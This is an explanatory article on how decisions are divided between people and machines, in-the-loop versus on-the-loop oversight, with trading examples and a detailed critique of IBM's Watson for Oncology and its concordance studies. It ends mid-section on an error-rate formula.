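# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop decisions in medical treatment and stock trading

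## Who decides: approval, supervision and full automation

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person contributes to it or approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine's decision takes effect by default, but a person can stop, change or correct it. A fully automated decision takes effect without anyone being able to intervene in that particular case. Engineers developed the ideas for remote-controlled vehicles, and the names became standard through the debate about autonomous weapons. People now use them for almost every kind of software, including software in hospitals and on stock exchanges.

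Decision support is software that gives a person options, scores or forecasts and leaves the decision to them. An early and much-discussed example in medicine was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which proposed cancer treatments to doctors. Stock markets went further towards letting software act. In algorithmic trading, a program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. But both fields use more than one arrangement. Machines already carry out some treatments, and people still approve some trades one at a time. Much of the work in both fields is mixed, with people deciding some steps or cases and machines deciding the others.

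Two hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. An oncologist has to choose a treatment plan for a patient with breast cancer, and a program can rank the possible drug combinations. A fund manager wants to sell 200,000 shares in one company, and a program can send the orders to the exchange.

### From undersea vehicles to weapons

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance. Human divers were near the limit of the depths they could reach safely, and no robot of the time could do the work alone, since many undersea jobs differ each time. The operator therefore gave the vehicle's computer a short task, such as taking a nut off a bolt, watched it work, and took back the controls if something went wrong. Engineers called this supervisory control, and Sheridan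 and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer on a scale of ten levels of automation.

The sale of the 200,000 shares illustrates the scale, in the condensed form later writers use. At level 1 the manager gets no help. At level 2 a program lists all the ways of selling, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the program carries out its suggestion if the manager approves. At level 6 it sells unless the manager vetoes the sale within a limited time. From level 7 up, it sells first. At level 7 it always reports the sale afterwards, at level 8 only if the manager asks, and at level 9 only if its own rules require it. At level 10 it sells without regard to the manager.

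A single level of automation poorly describes a job with several parts, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting), each with its own level. For the patient with breast cancer, software might automatically collect the scans and laboratory results and estimate the risk that the cancer returns, while the oncologist chooses the drugs and a nurse gives them. The fund might do nearly the opposite, with a manager who reads company reports and decides to sell, and a program that does all the selling. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. For example, an oncologist who no longer searches through the patient's record knows less about its contents when choosing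 a treatment.

The scale also implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejected this assumption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, putting automation and human control on separate axes and arguing for high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview that uses this scheme, distinguishes two ways of getting the balance wrong: over-automation, where the machine does a great deal and people control little of it, and over-control, where people control everything and the machine does little. A program that splits the sale into hundreds of small orders, while the manager can set a lowest price and halt the selling at any moment, scores high on both axes. If the manager insisted on approving each of those orders by hand, that would be over-control, and the approvals would probably not be finished before the market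 closed.

The "loop" terms became standard through their use for weapons. In *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the U.S. Air Force expected people to move from being in the loop to being on it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then sorted robotic weapons into three groups. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), a legal critique written in response, took its title from the same terms.

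The boundaries between these terms were not fixed. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive counted weapons under human supervision as "autonomous weapon systems". Human Rights Watch (2013) similarly extended its own term, "fully autonomous weapons", to weapons that technically have a person on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of it. The same problem arises in hospitals and on trading floors, where a person may be called a supervisor but have no real chance to supervise.

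### Approval and veto

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposed a causal test to distinguish a person "in" the loop from one "on" it. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without their contribution. A person is on the loop if decisions are produced by default but the person could step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

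The test divides the older scale between levels 5 and 6, which can look almost the same on a screen. Suppose the program proposes to sell all 200,000 shares at once and shows the manager a small window. At level 5 the window has an "approve" button, while at level 6 it has a "cancel" button and a sixty-second countdown to the sale. A manager who is watching the screen can stop a bad sale equally well in both cases. If the manager is at lunch, however, the fund still owns the shares an hour later at level 5 but has sold them at level 6. On the older scale this is one more step up in automation, whereas Baum and Laux see a change in the person's causal role.

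Whether to require approval or only supervision depends on whether the delay caused by an absent approver would be worse than the errors missed by an absent supervisor. Required approval makes sense for an oncologist's chemotherapy plan, because chemotherapy started by mistake can do lasting harm and a patient with breast cancer can usually wait a day for a signature. In a falling market, an hour's wait for a signature may cost a fund more than its trading program's mistakes would. The right choice also varies within each field. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks a heart out of a deadly rhythm, would be useless if it had to wait for a doctor.

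The test doesn't measure how well anyone does the job. An oncologist who clicks "approve" on every plan without reading it is still in the loop, because no treatment would start without the click. Baum and Laux accept this, but add that an attentive supervisor with a veto may protect people better than such an approver. As they read the European Union's AI Act, human oversight in the legal sense requires a person who not only has a place in the process but is also prepared and able to step in. They also consider a supervisor who watches closely, finds nothing wrong and does nothing. That supervisor makes no causal difference to the decision at hand, but the watching still has value because the supervisor would have stopped a bad decision.

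A person's position in the process also does not determine whether their judgement is independent of the machine. Baum and Laux call the human and the machine complementary if the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means, and hybrid if the judgement depends on the machine's way of representing the case. In their example, a doctor who has long overseen an early-warning system in intensive care may have absorbed its way of judging which patients are in danger, and may continue to use it even when rejecting or changing what the system proposes. Such a doctor is a weaker check on the system, because they may have learned to miss the same kinds of patient that it tends to miss.

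### Supervision before, during and after

People on the loop can correct the system at three different times. In real-time supervision ("synchronous" in Baum and Laux), a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. For example, a trader might watch the sale on a screen, with a kill switch that cancels the program's open orders at once and stops new ones. After-the-fact supervision ("asynchronous") means reviewing past decisions and correcting the system. The head of the trading desk might read the day's log, see that the program sold too fast in the last half hour, and change its settings for tomorrow, but today's sales stand. Advance supervision ("anticipatory") means setting limits before the program runs, such as a lowest acceptable price or a hard block, which rejects outright any order above a certain size.

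Supervision is real-time when the person can still change the individual decision, largely regardless of how much time has passed. If a hospital program adjusts drug doses overnight and the changes take effect at eight in the morning, a pharmacist who reviews them at seven supervises in real time, even though the program made some of the changes hours earlier. Baum and Laux class a batch of decisions that goes out only after review as real-time supervision with a delay, which fits awkwardly with their own definitions. If the batch cannot go out until the reviewer releases it, the reviewer is in the loop. The pharmacist is on the loop only because the new doses take effect at eight whether or not anybody has reviewed them.

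Advance supervision is easy to confuse with ordinary design, because every design choice also limits what a system can do later. Baum and Laux require that advance supervision happen while the system is in service, concern a particular place of use, and allow the person to revise the limit after seeing how the system behaves. A maximum dose meets these conditions if a hospital sets it for its own wards and reconsiders it every month, but it is part of the design if the manufacturer fixes it permanently.

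An individual decision can be fully automated even though people supervise the process around it. A trading program that reacts to a new price within a millisecond acts before anyone could object, but someone set its limits that morning and someone will read its log that night. Baum and Laux count both people as "on the loop". That is a broad use of the phrase, and readers will probably picture someone who could have stopped the order, so it is safer to also state whether the supervision happens before, during or after the decision. Baum and Laux think that for AI systems that act with great speed, opacity and scale, corrections during and after the action may be insufficient, while limits set in advance could remain workable.

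*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts supervision by the job that people do. In its hospital examples, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting errors in a machine-written report on one patient. A system designer provides systemic oversight by watching for drift, a change in the model's performance over time, and eventually retraining the system. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand retraining. Several layers are useful because each of these people can see something the others cannot. A radiologist looking at one scan cannot notice that the program's accuracy has slipped over the past thousand scans. The designer can notice it, but too late to help a patient whose scan the program has already misread.

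### Which decision?

Applying the causal test requires first specifying the decision. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a partly self-driving car, whose driver can have three different roles on the same trip. The driver is in the loop for lane changes because they have to confirm each one. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in, but a driver who can adjust how sensitive the brakes are supervises braking in advance.

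The sale of shares divides in the same way. The manager chooses which company's shares to sell, how many, and perhaps the lowest price. There is no sale without the manager, who is therefore in the loop for that decision. The program then chooses the timing and size of each small order. The manager can interrupt the selling as a whole and is on the loop for it, but no human is quick enough to stop an individual order on its way to the exchange. Whether a human approves the trades therefore depends on whether "trade" means the sale of 200,000 shares or a single order for 300 of them.

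In medicine, an oncologist may choose the drugs while software calculates the dose from the patient's weight and blood tests and a pump controls the infusion rate. If the hospital says that a doctor approves every treatment, that is true of the choice of drugs, but the patient still doesn't know who would notice a mistake in the dose.

Some processes are neither human-in-the-loop nor human-on-the-loop unless they are divided into parts. For example, a program might renew routine prescriptions by itself and pass unusual ones to a doctor, which is known as escalation. The doctor is not in the loop for the process as a whole, because most renewals go through without one. Read strictly, Baum and Laux's definitions don't put the doctor on the loop either, because they require every default run of the process to produce a decision, and the unusual cases wait until the doctor acts. This is best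 treated as a mixed process, with one arrangement for routine renewals and another for unusual cases.

### AI in the loop, or no loop at all

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think that much of what people call human-in-the-loop software is misnamed. They classify systems by who controls the decision. When users send corrections to a service that recommends videos, the software weighs the corrections and decides what to show, so the human is in the machine's loop. In their contrasting case, a physician prescribes steroid tablets for knee pain in a patient with diabetes, and a program suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or she may change the prescription because the patient had never mentioned the diabetes. She controls the decision and would have treated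 the patient without the program. Natarajan and colleagues call this AI-in-the-loop, which is close to what others call decision support.

Baum and Laux's causal test removes the person and checks whether a decision is still made. Natarajan and colleagues in effect remove the machine. The two tests measure different things, and it helps to run both. Suppose one oncologist picks a plan from a list ranked by software, and another signs plans that a program has written from start to finish. Both are in the loop by the causal test, since neither patient gets treatment without them. Without the software, the first oncologist could carry on more or less as before, but the second would have nothing to sign. Natarajan and colleagues class treatment planning and investment advice as work in which the human should decide with the machine's help. They class fraud detection as a task to automate, although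 people confirm what the machine flags. If that confirmation is mandatory, those people are gates by the causal test.

The choice of name affects how people evaluate the software. Accuracy is a reasonable measure of the whole system when the machine is in control, but when a doctor is in control it does not show whether patients do better, because the doctor may ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or already know the answer. Natarajan and colleagues would judge software that advises a doctor by its effect on the wider process, including health outcomes. They also note that one kind of task can be part of the other. Checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined problem that suits automation, but it is part of general diagnosis and treatment, which are much less well defined.

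In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say they would rather drop the "in the loop" metaphor. They write that Sheridan's undersea vehicles had an actual loop, in which information flowed from the sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the motors. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. When a company promises a human in the loop, listeners can take it as a promise of control even if the human only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this vagueness "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They also dislike "computers in the loop", because it still implies a meaningful loop. They advise anyone who encounters "human in the loop" to ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions, and what evidence there is that the human has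 any effect.

Those are good questions, but Wilson and colleagues go too far when they say that decision systems have no analogue of Sheridan's loop. A program that sells 200,000 shares may push the price down, detect the lower price and slow its selling, which is a control loop in the original engineering sense. An oncologist who changes the drugs after each scan is also part of a control loop, though each cycle takes weeks. The terms remain usable as long as whoever uses them names the decision and says what happens if the person does nothing.

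### How the two fields differ

How well a person can approve or supervise decisions depends a good deal on how much time the work allows and how soon errors become visible. An oncologist usually has time to supervise in real time, but a trader watching individual orders does not. Supervision after the fact is easier in trading, because a program that sells ten times too many shares leaves plain evidence in the account within minutes, while a second-best cancer treatment may look like bad luck for years. A hospital therefore has more reason to focus on checking a plan before treatment starts, and a trading firm has more reason to set limits in advance and monitor the results. The contrast is sharpest between a cancer treatment plan and the small orders that a program sends. The manager's original decision to sell resembles the oncologist's choice in being slow and hard to judge even in hindsight.

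| | Treatment plan for one patient | Order to sell shares |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often days for a cancer plan; minutes or seconds in an emergency | Hours or days to choose the trade; as little as a fraction of a millisecond for a program to place an order |
| Number of decisions | A few plans a day for one doctor, each for a different patient | One choice to sell can become hundreds or thousands of small orders |
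| Reversibility | Doctors can stop a drug, but they cannot undo surgery, radiation or lasting side effects | A trader can cancel an order before it finds a buyer; afterwards the fund can buy the shares back, but only at the current price |
| How soon an error becomes visible | Hours or days for a badly wrong dose; months or years for a poor choice of treatment, and sometimes never, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on another plan | Seconds or minutes for a wrong size or price; months for a poor choice of trade, and luck can hide it |

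## Watson for Oncology and its cancer treatment recommendations

Watson for Oncology was a program that ranked treatments for individual cancer patients and left the choice to their doctors. IBM's original Watson, a question-answering system, became famous by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2012, IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, that its doctors would teach a version of Watson to recommend treatments. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014. No treatment could start until a doctor chose it, so the doctors were in the loop under Baum and Laux's causal test. The product still disappointed many users, mostly because of problems that a doctor's approval could do little to fix.

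### From the patient's record to a ranked list

A case began with data entry, much of it done by hand. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a breast cancer module with 270 attributes that could affect the choice of treatment, including the tumour's characteristics, earlier treatments, other illnesses, genetic results and the state of the major organs. The software used those relevant to the case. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017) describes a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida who spent about 90 minutes a week entering data before clicking a button labelled "Ask Watson". IBM said the software could also extract information from doctors' notes, though a clinician had to verify it. Whoever entered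 the data made part of the judgement before the software ran, for instance by deciding how to turn a vague clinic note into a score for the patient's fitness.

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught the software what to do with such data. Reporters whose article ran in Scientific American sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where five IBM engineers met with a surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in cancer drugs. The doctors decided which treatments the software should recommend in one clinical situation after another. One question was how to treat patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon noted that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that randomised trials do not cover every decision. They still had to give the software an answer. It learned from these doctors' preferences,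 not from data on how long patients lived on different treatments.

Many of the training cases were patients the doctors and engineers had invented. In July 2017 the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, according to internal IBM slides that the medical news site STAT obtained for *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The slides also show that only one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the developers had started with real patients' histories in 2014, but that old cases reflect old standards of care and a narrower range of treatments. That defence is reasonable, since software trained on prescriptions from 2010 would recommend treatments from that year. The small number of cases is harder to defend, because ten yes-or-no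 facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, and about a hundred cases leave most of those combinations without an example.

The software then sorted treatments into three groups by colour: green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". It also showed medical articles about the treatments. The ranking came from the training and a separate search found the articles, though a user could easily assume that the ranking was based on them. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told the reporters that for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the software recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy that he normally used only when it had. The study it offered in support was about patients whose cancer *had* spread to the lymph nodes. Kang could see that the evidence did not fit, but could not find out why the software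 had ranked the drug so highly.

The oncologist could follow the list, modify a treatment or ignore the software. Often the software didn't change the treatment. For a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer at Jupiter, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said that the accompanying articles gave him more confidence in the plan, though he learned nothing new from them. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the patient sat with five doctors in front of a large screen showing the recommendations. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, thought that the screen helped junior doctors contradict senior ones.

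### What IBM advertised and what the software computed

IBM's descriptions of the product differed a good deal from how it worked.

| What IBM's staff or website told customers | How the software worked |
|---|---|
| It could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care | It ranked treatments according to what its trainers had taught it |
| It had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results" | Its trainers taught it with between 106 and 635 cases per cancer, many or all of them invented, and it did not learn from patients' outcomes |
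| The sheer amount of data removed any bias | Its rankings reflected the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital |

IBM later said that Deborah DiSanzo, the executive who made the claim about bias, had been speaking about Watson in general. But some customers had understood Watson for Oncology in much the same way. A doctor at Jupiter told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation", and the head of a hospital group in New Jersey believed that its database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer.

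Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, openly defended the hospital's influence on the rankings. He said the hospital follows trials where they exist, and that where they don't, the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients is the next best thing. A generalist who rarely sees a certain cancer might well want to know what a specialist in New York would do, so the product would have been sensible with an accurate label. The misleading label was a problem for the doctor who had to approve a treatment, because it makes sense to defer more readily to the results of thousands of patients worldwide than to the opinion of one or two colleagues.

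### The Manipal study

Most published research on the product measured concordance, the share of cases in which a machine's recommendation matches that of human experts. The best-known study took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. The hospitals' tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases, had chosen treatments for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016. In 2016 two trained oncology fellows entered the same cases into the software. A case counted as concordant if the board's treatment was in the green or amber group.

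Concordance with the board's original decisions was 73%. The medical newspaper The Hospitalist, which reported the results from a conference in December 2016, gave figures of 79% for the 514 cancers that had not spread to other parts of the body and 46% for the 124 that had. After the board reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with the software, concordance rose to 90%. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for IBM, reported a final figure of 93% in the full study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*.

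In a blog post in *Journal Review*, health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018) criticized the paper, pointing out that the board's original treatment was in the green group in only 46% of cases (coincidentally the same figure as for metastatic disease). The rest of the 73% came from the amber group, and the paper did not state how many treatments that group usually contained. A match with one of two treatments would be much more impressive than a match with one of ten. The study also left out several rarer types of breast cancer for which the software had no training. Nobody checked whether the two fellows would have entered the same case in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the performance came from the software and how much from the people who prepared its data.

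The rise from 73% has at least two explanations. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a 2016 blog post by the deputy chief health officer of its Watson Health division, presents the rise as a sign that the software had kept up with science. On this account, some of the treatments the board chose in 2014 were out of date by 2016, and when the board reconsidered them with current knowledge, it chose what the software already recommended. New drugs and guidelines were indeed the stated reason for the second review.

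Coiera gave a less flattering explanation. The board reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with the software, so concordance could rise or stay the same but could not fall. If the board had also reconsidered the cases in which it had agreed, it might have changed its mind on some of them.

Reviewing only the disagreements a second time could raise concordance even if medicine had not changed. Suppose the board was simply inconsistent, with a 73% chance of matching the software each time it considered a case. Of the 27% of cases that didn't match the first time, 73% would match the second time, which adds about 20 percentage points and brings the total to the published 93%. (With separate chances of 79% and 46% for the two groups of patients, the total is 91%.) If the board had reconsidered every case, concordance would have stayed at 73%. Real tumour boards are surely more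 consistent than this, and newer treatments probably account for part of the rise. But the design can't separate the two explanations. A second review of all 638 cases, or even of a random sample of the agreements, could have done so.

Blinding does not solve this problem. Somashekhar and colleagues called the second review blinded, while IBM and the trade publication Healio (2016) called the whole study double-blind. If the board did not see the software's answers, it could not copy them, but it still received only the cases that had produced a disagreement. Any member who knew the design could therefore infer that the software had recommended something other than the board's original choice.

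The low concordance rate for metastatic cancer also has two possible explanations. IBM wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had often overridden good recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. Its example was a woman who wanted the best regimen that would not cause nausea or hair loss before her daughter's wedding. Such cases surely occur, but the concordance rate would be the same if the software had been wrong in those cases. A treatment that doesn't fit what the patient wants is also a poor recommendation for that patient, even if it is the most effective one on average.

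Concordance elsewhere varied widely, from 23.2% to 95.83% across the 26 studies of the product covered by *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review. A Danish hospital decided against buying it after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department, said the software relied too much on American studies. In South Korea, researchers found the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that the software most often recommended for breast cancer. Concordance therefore partly measured how closely a hospital's habits and budget resembled those of Memorial Sloan Kettering. One result from within the United States also hints at this. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*,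 three American breast cancer experts chose a green option in 78.5% of their reviews, and the one who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering did so most often (84%, against 75% for the others). With only three doctors, that difference could easily be chance.

### The Bumrungrad study

Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to find out whether the software's recommendations or the doctors' treatments were better when the two differed. They took patients treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok in 2017 and 2018, and paired each patient's treatment with one of the software's green options. The treating doctors had not seen the software's recommendations. Where the two treatments differed, a panel of four oncologists from the hospital rated both without knowing which came from the software. IBM paid for the study, and some of its employees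 were co-authors.

| Result for each pair of treatments | Pairs (of 313) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, so the panel did not review them | 166 | 53% |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 | 17% |
| Only the software's treatment unacceptable | 47 | 15% |
| Only the doctors' treatment unacceptable | 19 | 6% |
| Both unacceptable | 28 | 9% |

The last three rows make up the 94 pairs, or 30%, in which the panel rejected at least one treatment. It rejected 75 of the software's treatments and 47 of the doctors'. If all the identical treatments were acceptable, the software's options were acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' choices in 85%. Because the panel rejected some of the doctors' choices too, they are an imperfect standard for judging the software.

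Both the software and the doctors made errors in individual cases. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the software proposed a chemotherapy combination the panel considered too toxic at that age. For a patient with a large breast tumour, the doctors had prescribed only a hormone-blocking drug, and the panel preferred the software's plan, which included chemotherapy. In principle, doctors who saw the software's list could have corrected its error in the first case and noticed their own error in the second.

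"Unacceptable" here meant only that a treatment did not comply with the hospital's own practices. The panel met in 2019, after some of those practices had changed, so it may have rejected treatments that were reasonable when the patients received them. The comparison also favours the local doctors, who knew what the hospital usually did. Blinding kept the panel from favouring a treatment because a human had chosen it, but it could not remove the panel's preference for the hospital's practices.

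### Why agreement is not accuracy

A hospital that chose between two programs by their concordance with doctors could buy the worse one. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each has one best treatment, and doctors choose it for 80 of them. Program A matches the doctors for 90 patients, including the 20 they got wrong, and makes 10 new mistakes. Its concordance is 90%, but it is right for only 70 patients. Program B matches the doctors for the 80 patients they got right and chooses the best treatment for the other 20, so it is right for all 100 patients with a concordance of 80%.

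The Bangkok panel found a case in which the software and the doctors had made the same mistake. For a patient with stage III rectal cancer, both had proposed fluorouracil and radiation in slightly different forms, and the panel considered both plans out of date. If the plans had been identical, the study would have recorded an agreement and the panel would never have seen them. A disagreement does not show which plan is wrong. When the panel rejected only one of the two treatments, it rejected the software's in 47 cases and the doctors' in 19. In many other cases, it found both acceptable.

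High concordance alone doesn't make a program useful. Vincent The, whose company was helping to introduce the product in the Netherlands, told STAT that he did not care whether it agreed with treatment guidelines and wanted to know whether it would "challenge us in our thinking". After the Bangkok hospital added its own stomach cancer guidelines to the software, its programme manager, Nan Chen, told the reporters that the doctors were not very interested in hearing back what they had just taught it. A program that agrees with doctors can still have some value if it saves time. The Manipal board took an average of 20 minutes to collect and analyse the data on a case, while the software took a median of 40 seconds. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the study there, said that for every case the board discussed there were five it had no time for. But a fast answer helps those patients only if it is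 a good one, and concordance in the cases the board did discuss is weak evidence that it is.

Neither the Manipal nor the Bumrungrad study measured whether patients lived longer, suffered fewer side effects or felt better because a doctor had used the software. The closest evidence Suwanvecho and colleagues cite is a study of high-risk breast cancer in which a tumour board using the software changed 5% of its decisions and followed guidelines more closely. Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer until August 2017, dismissed the demand for a clinical trial before the product went on sale, saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison doesn't work, because a jumper almost certainly dies without a parachute, whereas patients at Manipal had a tumour board even if it didn't use the software.

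### The "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations

Norden was much more critical inside the company. In June and July 2017 he gave the two slide presentations that STAT later saw in part. They contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified. Norden largely blamed the training, saying that it used too few cases, that their number was chosen "without statistical input", and that the doctors' advice sometimes departed from the widely used guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American alliance of cancer centres. A doctor at Jupiter had told IBM that the hospital bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

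In one example, the software recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a prominent warning that the drug can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from a test of the system and did not concern a real patient. The hospital saw the example as a reason to test the system and leave decisions to doctors.

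IBM replied that it had used feedback and new evidence to improve the software, with 11 releases in the past year, some of which added national guidelines. IBM also called the report inaccurate and out of date, and said that its cancer and genetics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients in 230 hospitals, according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). The slides were a year old, so the point about timing is fair, but the patient and hospital numbers show only that people used the products.

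Morris also wrote that no patients were harmed. The evidence for that is limited because STAT reported only that the documents did not mention any harm, and its reporters had seen only parts of them. A second-best treatment can also do harm that nobody traces back to the software.

Norden, a co-author of the Manipal paper, also told colleagues in the slides that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings ...". He warned that a rigorous study would be risky for a product already on sale and could be "embarrassing at best". This fits Coiera's criticism of the second review at Manipal, although Coiera worked only from the published paper and considered the bias inadvertent.

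### The MD Anderson project and the sale

People often confuse Watson for Oncology with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate system that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston built with IBM's technology. The hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The system was supposed to read patients' records and the medical literature, and to help doctors elsewhere treat patients as MD Anderson's specialists would. It started with one group of blood disorders, then expanded to five types of leukaemia and later to lung cancer.

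The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) gives the cost as $62.1 million. The technology magazine CIO reported that almost $40 million of this went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC. Doctors never used the adviser to treat patients. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and different writing styles, was much harder than anyone had expected. In 2016 the hospital replaced its electronic records system, and nobody adapted the adviser to the new one.

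The auditors examined contracts and purchasing and explicitly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked. IBM made the same point in a statement to Engadget (2017), adding that the system had reached 90% accuracy in its advice on lung cancer. The project therefore provides evidence of poor management and of how hard it is to connect such software to a hospital, but little evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's recommendations.

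By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The Watson Health division as a whole had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In 2022 IBM sold the division's data and analytics assets to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### What the approving doctor could and could not catch

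An oncologist's approval protected patients best against recommendations that plainly conflicted with the facts of the case. Almost any cancer doctor would have refused to give bevacizumab to a man who was bleeding severely. A local doctor would also notice if a drug was unavailable or not covered by insurance. In Taiwan, where doctors often prescribe lower doses than in the United States to limit side effects, oncologists expected to adjust the recommendations routinely. Doctors could also ask patients what they wanted, which the software had little information about.

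All of this depends on a doctor who could have chosen the treatment without help. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, generalists followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those figures come from Chen, the Bangkok programme manager, whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital and who considered the arrangement a great success. He may have been right, since the patients' alternative was a doctor with little or no cancer training. But the approval of those doctors added hardly any protection against a bad recommendation. Specialists could check the software but seldom needed it, while the doctors who needed it most were the least able to check it. (Even experts sometimes accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it, a tendency known as automation bias.)

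Doctors reviewing one patient at a time could not detect some of the software's faults. The trainers might never have included a good treatment, and a busy doctor has little reason to look for one missing from the list. If the doctor and the software were both behind the latest research, the software's recommendation would match the doctor's choice and make the doctor more confident in it. This was a real risk. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation, and that updating the software was a struggle.

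A doctor in Florida or Bangkok also could not see that one or two people had trained the system on a few hundred cases. IBM was better placed to notice repeated mistakes because it received customers' complaints, as Norden's slides show. The approving doctors were probably a decent safeguard against the worst individual recommendations, but their review could not replace testing the product before IBM sold it.

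### Cancer decision support since Watson

Software for cancer treatment in 2025 and 2026 still mostly advises doctors and tumour boards, and researchers still often evaluate it by concordance. The 2026 review of tools for tumour boards includes more studies of Watson for Oncology than of any other system, although IBM had given up the business years earlier.

Another approach is to write treatment guidelines into the software as explicit rules, which makes it easier to trace a recommendation to its source. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer*, a review from 2025, describes a tool built this way from three sets of breast cancer guidelines, which also marks how strong the evidence is for each recommendation. When doctors on a tumour board changed a decision after using it, the new decision was better than the old one in 75% of cases and no better in the rest. This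 result is more useful to a hospital than concordance because it compares the doctors' decisions with and without the software.

Results from OncoDoc2, an older guideline tool, show how hard such changes can be to interpret. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a 2023 review, reports that concordance between OncoDoc2 and breast cancer boards was 72.9% when the boards worked without the tool and 93.4% when they used it. The figures at Manipal were almost the same, but the boards using OncoDoc2 had seen its advice. That advice may have reminded them of guidelines they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to it when their first plan was better.

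## What a doctor's review adds to a machine's recommendation

A doctor who reviews a machine's recommendations can remove errors, but can also add some by rejecting good advice. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat catching errors as only part of the doctor's role. A harder goal is synergy, their term for a person and a machine doing better together than either does alone. To achieve it, the doctor has to reject bad recommendations and accept good ones.

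### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose a machine gives a wrong recommendation in a share *e* of cases. The doctor catches a share *d* of the wrong recommendations and replaces them with the right treatment, but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part counts the machine's errors that the doctor misses, and the second counts the correct recommendations that the doctor spoils.

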